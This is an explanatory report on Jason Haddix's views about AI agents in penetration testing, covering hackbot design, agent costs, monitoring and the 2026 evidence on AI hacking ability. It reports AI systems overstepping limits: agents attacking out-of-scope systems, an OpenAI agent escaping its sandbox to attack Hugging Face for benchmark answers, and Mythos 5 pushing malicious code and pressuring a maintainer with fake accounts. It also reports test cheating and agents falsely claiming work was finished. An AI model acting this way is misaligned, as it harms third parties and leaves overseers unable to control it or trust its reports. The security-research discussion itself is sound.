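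David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything that enters and leaves the model, along with its tool calls. Failed calls are especially useful because an attacker usually needs several attempts to refine an attack. But full conversations may contain addresses, complaints and health details, and an attacker could steal the log or the company could expose it by accident, as one of Haddix's clients did.

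The retailer could keep less by recording only which reviews the assistant retrieved and which tools it called. An investigator could then trace the lamp problem without reading any customer's messages. These records would help much less with an attack spread over a long conversation, because the evidence is in the wording. The retailer could also use NOVA, a tool Haddix recommends, which compares prompts with written rules and logs the matches. It would store fewer conversations, but only those that resemble attacks someone has already described. The retailer's lawyers and security team need to decide what to store before launch, because the company can't recover conversations it didn't keep.

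A company also needs a way to act on what its monitoring shows. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC's interim advice includes being able to halt an agent quickly. Haddix's list for South includes neither monitoring nor an off switch.

### Scoring projects before launch

Security teams rarely have time to examine every new project in depth. In Executive Offense's *Security in a post-Mythos world* (2026), Haddix describes an internal portal that uses a language model to sort projects by risk. A team submits its plans and technology choices, and the model scores the project from 1 to 10 against risk factors the company has chosen. The security team does a full threat model for projects that score 7 or above, and the rest wait for a regular scheduled assessment.

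He recommends running the model at a low temperature, which reduces random variation in its answers. The company must also explain its business in the instructions, including what data each application uses and what it makes public on purpose. A bot that only answers questions from the retailer's published returns policy might score 3, and the shop assistant, which handles order records, refunds and public reviews, might score 9.

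Haddix says he has seen the portal work at several organisations, but he gives no figures for how often it underrates a dangerous project. A low temperature makes the scores more consistent but not more accurate. The teams that fill in the form may also want a low score, and may leave out a risky connection or add one after approval. The security team could check for underrated projects by fully reviewing a random sample of those that scored below 7.

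The form could also ask whether the project needs an agent at all. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in four other countries, advises organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work. Dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

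In the same newsletter, Haddix argues that fixing flaws has always been harder than finding them. Companies already find flaws with scanners, bug bounties and penetration testers. For each flaw, someone must judge how urgent it is, find out who owns the affected system and locate every machine running the software. Someone must then write and review a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and get approval to install it. Models such as Claude Mythos now find flaws in bulk, so he expects ten times as many findings and ten times as much of this work.

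He also writes there that scale was "always the bottleneck", because there were never enough people to read all the code. Both claims can be true because nobody had found every flaw, but companies already knew about more than they could repair. The tenfold increase is his forecast, and he gives no data on repair times. Still, his argument is more credible because he earns his living by finding flaws.

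His remedy is to divide the repair process into small steps and automate them one at a time, starting with dull work such as updating tickets and inventories. The automation then needs maintenance too. According to Video Highlight, he was enthusiastic in the NetworkChuck interview about doing this with n8n, a tool that connects software into automated workflows. By February 2026 he was telling readers to stop reading and patch n8n, because researchers had disclosed flaws that let an attacker take over an installation without logging in.

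## How he uses AI agents, and what he leaves to human testers

Haddix automates much of his own work and has earned bug bounties with a hackbot. The word predates his newsletter on the subject. Thacker (2024) had seen it in a 2023 Black Hat talk, and in *All About Hackbots* he used it for automated systems that use AI to find flaws in well-defended live applications. In his design advice, Haddix assumes that such a system will waste money and report made-up findings unless someone restricts what it does.

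### Small agents with narrow jobs

In Executive Offense's *AI Hackbots*, Haddix compares an agent to an intern who needs a one-sentence job description. He has one agent explore the target, another sort the possible findings and another write the report. He splits the search for flaws further, with a separate agent for each of three forms of SQL injection, an attack on databases through web forms. He writes that accuracy goes "way up" when each agent has a narrower task, though he gives no measurements. PentesterLab (2026), a training company, gave beginners the same advice in June.

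Each agent gets its own background material. Haddix collects published bug reports, rewrites them in a single format and adds known test inputs and a list of related technical terms, which keeps the model on the right subject. For rare flaws he has a model write imitation reports, then adjusts them by hand. Some of his best agents rely on tricks he never published, including a set for the business software ServiceNow, so his results are hard for anyone else to reproduce. He thinks this private knowledge explains why an experienced bug hunter gets good results from a model that produces generic output when simply told to hack a website.

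Ordinary scripts do the repeatable work, such as listing a site's pages, because they are cheaper and more consistent than a model. In Executive Offense's *Killer Agent Framework features*, his example is counting the files in a directory, where a model may guess but a command returns the exact number. The model then interprets the result. He admits that this approach loses the useful hunches a model sometimes produces when it does the work itself.

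Agents that run too long start to invent things, so Haddix adds a kill switch. He also wants a sandbox with network access off by default, a log of every action, and human approval for risky steps. The approval rules can differ by tool, so a hackbot testing the furniture retailer might read product pages unsupervised but need a tester's approval to file a refund. This approval helps only if the tester reads the request, and most of Anthropic's paid testers apparently did not.

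Haddix turned these lessons into a course, "Building Hack Bots with Claude Code". He opened limited advance orders in February 2026 and planned to release it in the middle of the second quarter.

### What an agent costs to run

In Executive Offense's *RSA 2026* (April 2026), Haddix estimated that running agents around the clock costs about $72,000 a year. He started from $100 to $200 a day for one heavy user who pays the AI company by usage. His total matches only the top of that range, which comes to about $6,000 a month. At $100 a day, the cost would be about $36,000 a year.

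| Arrangement | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|
| Top-tier subscriptions | $7,200 to $10,000 |
| One instance at $100 a day | $36,000 |
| One instance at $200 a day | $72,000 |
| Two or three instances at $200 a day | $144,000 to $216,000 |
| Five instances at $200 a day | $360,000 |

Haddix calls running agents all day on these subscriptions a grey area, though the price looks like a bargain. His friends at the AI companies told him that they had designed the plans for developers who write code for four to eight hours a day, a few days a week. Testers who share one instance have to take turns, so Haddix suggests doubling or tripling the budget to give everyone their own, which would cover a team of two or three. The last row, which does not come from Haddix, shows the cost for five.

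Haddix says $72,000 is less than most junior testers earn, but he gives no salary figure. His comparison leaves out the wages of the person he insists must supervise the agent. It also leaves out the costs of employing a junior beyond salary, and counting those would favour the agent. A consultancy would learn more by comparing the same team with and without the agent. Haddix thinks one instance could make five testers work like ten, but he is unsure that it saves Arcanum much time, because reporting and repeated set-up still take so long. Arcanum's gain is mostly better testing, which will cover the agent's cost only if clients pay more for a better test or choose the firm because of it.

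Some people spend far less. Black Lantern Security (2026) reported in May that the security firm Calif and the researcher Mathieu Tarral had earned $57,000 from Google for two flaws in its Chrome browser, using a $20-a-month subscription. The $20 doesn't include their own time, and people rarely publicise the months when they found nothing. In July the newsletter tl;dr sec raised the question of how many leading bug hunters had built hackbots that made a profit after the cost of the model.

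A consultancy could also run an open model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own hardware. In April Haddix put such models 10 to 20% behind the best commercial ones for security testing. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured the gap in time, and found in July that leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. By then Haddix had also noticed the open model GLM 5.2 catching up. He thinks firms that advertise "agentic" pentests but run everything on one supplier's product may have no business if that supplier changes its terms overnight. Running its own model would protect a consultancy from that risk.

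### Why he keeps a person in the loop

Haddix says roughly 98% of the industry's AI-assisted testing is "still heavily human in the loop", meaning that a person directs, checks or corrects the agent while it works. The figure is an impression from his own work and from conversations around the RSA Conference. He cites no survey and does not say whether he is counting companies, tests or hours. His reasons for involving people are more useful than the figure, because a client can check them against its own tests.

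False findings come first in his list. One of his agents reported a "critical" flaw in a client's application that supposedly let anyone open records they had no right to see, but Haddix found that the client had made the data public on purpose. Three months earlier, in the February issue of Executive Offense, he had praised XBOW, a company that builds autonomous testing agents, for finding genuine flaws of this type. A model can evidently recognise the pattern, but Haddix's agent lacked information about which records were private. A client can supply that before the test begins.

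Submitting AI-generated bug reports without checking them benefits nobody. The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, ended their bug bounty in February 2026 because worthless AI-generated reports were taking up too much of their time.

Business logic is harder to check because every step may be legitimate. Suppose the furniture retailer offers a first-order discount and a loyalty voucher, and a customer who combines them can buy a lamp for nothing. The website has processed both offers correctly. A tester must know that the retailer never meant customers to combine them to recognize this as a flaw. Haddix wrote in April that agents could not discover this kind of fraud on their own. That is probably too strong, since a tester could give an agent the retailer's pricing rules and ask it to look for contradictions. But someone would still have to write down the rules, including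 those the staff take for granted.

Haddix has also seen agents declare a test finished with parts of the application untouched, so a person has to notice what they missed and send them back. He sometimes has a second model criticise the first model's report. AISI reported a related problem in July, having found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking ability. An agent's claim to have finished is therefore weak evidence, and the client should ask for a record of what it tried.

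The most serious problem is that agents can go out of scope, which means attacking systems that the client hasn't authorised the testers to attack. Haddix writes that this has happened in his team's bounty hunts even with explicit instructions or guardrails, though he doesn't give details or say how often. An agent that attacks the retailer's payment provider, which never agreed to a test, could cause damage for which the testing firm is legally responsible.

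Later incidents were worse than anything he described. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to steal the answers to the benchmark it was supposed to solve. According to PentesterLab, it took roughly 17,600 actions across the company's cloud systems, internal networks and source code. The same month, in a test by AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less.

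Written instructions are therefore a poor way to keep an agent within scope. The testing firm should also configure the network so that the agent can reach only the authorised systems, and have someone available who can stop it. The Hugging Face attack shows that even network restrictions can fail, since the agent got out through an outside service that ran code for it.

### Claude Mythos, and whether AI brings scale or skill

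In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find hundreds of flaws in software that had been in use for decades. Anthropic did not release it publicly, and presented the restriction as in the public interest. It gave access to Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike and a small group of other organisations so that defenders could repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Over 99% of the flaws that Mythos had found were still unpatched that month, according to Resilient Cyber (2026).

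Haddix discussed the model with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an AI researcher at XBOW, and gave his own view in the May issue of Executive Offense. He doesn't think finding bugs in source code is especially hard. On this view, too few people have been reading code such as Firefox and the Linux kernel's drivers, and AI can do the same work on a much larger scale.

He also thought many of the reported results were inflated. Much of the work was source-assisted, meaning the model had access to the program's code. Black-box testing, in which the tester examines a running system from outside, is usually harder to automate. Other reported bugs were impossible to exploit or were in neglected projects, of a kind he said would have fallen over "if I sneezed". He told readers to check the type of test, the targets and the proof of exploitation before spending money based on an announcement.

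Bruce Schneier, a veteran security writer, also emphasises scale in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), but finds it more alarming. He compares AI's effect on thinking to the industrial revolution's effect on physical work. He expects models to find weaknesses in many systems of rules besides software, because people designed those systems for human speeds of thought. The two men can agree about what the model does and still disagree about how much it matters. A flaw was safe in practice if no one had time to find it, and a large increase in scale removes that safety even if the model has no new skill.

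Haddix understood why Anthropic had held Mythos back, but would have preferred a wider release. Large firms with mature security teams got the best tool before small firms did. He compared the argument to the one over Metasploit, which critics accused of arming attackers, but acknowledged that Metasploit packaged known attacks, whereas Mythos could find unknown flaws on demand.

He also doubted that the restriction would last. A group on the chat service Discord had already got into the model by guessing its name in a web address, because nothing checked whether they had permission to use it. He predicted a wider release, and by June Anthropic had released Mythos to the public with added guardrails, under the name Fable. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found led the American government to bar people who were not US citizens from using either model. This left small foreign companies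 worse off than small American ones, a division Haddix had not anticipated when he complained about large firms.

### The April claims after December

Haddix made two claims in April that later results can test. He wrote that 99% of AI hacking agents, even with human guidance, were not finding new kinds of vulnerability. He also wrote that agents were poor at chaining, which means combining flaws in different systems into one attack. For example, an attacker might use a web server's flaw to get a temporary cloud password, then use a badly configured account to gain more permissions. Haddix wrote that "the agent sees individual findings" while a human sees the chain.

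The claim about chaining no longer held by the end of the year. By July, according to tl;dr sec, two bug hunters had built a hackbot that could do it. One of its best results was a chain from a leaked Google API key to top-level control of an internal Google portal with about 60,000 users. Its builders may have guided it, so that case alone would not disprove the claim. But the agent that attacked Hugging Face moved between cloud systems, networks and source code in pursuit of a goal that nobody had set.

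In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the clearest evidence. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI's designers had not planted a route through it, so a model had to find its own. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median cost was $168, less than one day costs at the upper end of Haddix's April estimate.

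In April, Haddix ranked attacks on internal networks as the least developed use of AI agents, behind source-code review, automated crash testing and black-box tests of websites. Eight months later, agents were reliably completing such an attack.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their safeguards against misuse, no defenders were watching the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. A consultancy using the public versions would also face refusals. Haddix had found these increasingly common but inconsistent, so the same request might succeed in a new session. Twelve successes show that the model can reliably beat this one network, but not how many real companies it could break into, particularly where staff respond to alarms.

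His claim about original research is harder to judge. He thinks models are very good at finding new examples of known types of flaw, but he distinguishes these from types that nobody has described before. AISI reported that both Astra models did original security research in Zero Energy. That is strong evidence against the idea that agents only repeat published methods, but an unplanned route into a network can still consist of known types of flaw.

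Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides a second measure, from tests in which models had to find flaws in real software and hardware that were not publicly known. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the difficulty labels are rough.

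An attacker may not need originality. In TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, published in November, Justin Elze argues that autonomous tools can get into systems through persistence and many attempts. This supports Haddix's view that AI supplies scale.

The speed of change explains part of his error. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend. Haddix had added "not yet" to his claim about original research, and he told readers that some of his opinions had changed within a week.

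He adjusted his position slightly in the summer. In June he and Bonner discussed Fable's large gains in code auditing, the area where he had always rated AI highest. His August essay still treated AI as a multiplier of human expertise, but it came out months before the Zero Energy result, which weakens the case for having a person spot the chain. In September, though, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did, which strengthens the case for having a person enforce the scope.

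### Where the next testers will come from

Junior testers have traditionally learned by finding simple flaws, and Haddix expects AI to take over much of that work. He proposes journeyman programmes, in which newcomers work beside experienced testers and learn how those testers direct an agent and why they choose one method over another. He warns senior testers against replacing a team with ten coding agents and giving up mentoring, since the expertise that makes agents useful comes from years of practice.

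His cost estimate makes the proposal harder to carry out. If an agent costs less than a junior, a consultancy that trains juniors pays more in the short term, and a competitor can hire them once they are good. Haddix does not say how long a programme should last or who should pay for it. Large clients could help by requiring their suppliers to include trainees on a test, though they would have to pay part of the cost.

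According to Bonner's summary, Haddix also argued in his August essay that demand for defenders should rise because attackers have AI too. Demand could rise without creating many jobs for beginners. Bonner also mentions a ten-year-old who solved all five prompt injection challenges at Arcanum's DEF CON table, but that is little evidence about hiring.

AI is also undermining hacking competitions, another traditional training ground. In a capture-the-flag contest, players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find hidden pieces of text. Haddix wrote in May that AI could solve most of the challenges, including some that had taken months to build. At a conference in Denver, the runner-up had more or less given Claude Code the problems and let it work. Some organisers now limit how quickly players can send requests, or hide prompt injections in the challenges to confuse an agent. Haddix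 doesn't consider either a clean solution.

He suggests going back to live events, where perhaps 15 hackers gather in a room and attack a real company's site under a legal contract. He thinks AI could not trivially solve the challenges in that format, though he said so before the autumn's models appeared. Competitors could bring agents to a live event too, and an agent that went out of scope would be attacking real systems. If the purpose is to teach beginners, the organisers could ask them to explain why each finding is a flaw, the skill Haddix most wants newcomers to learn.
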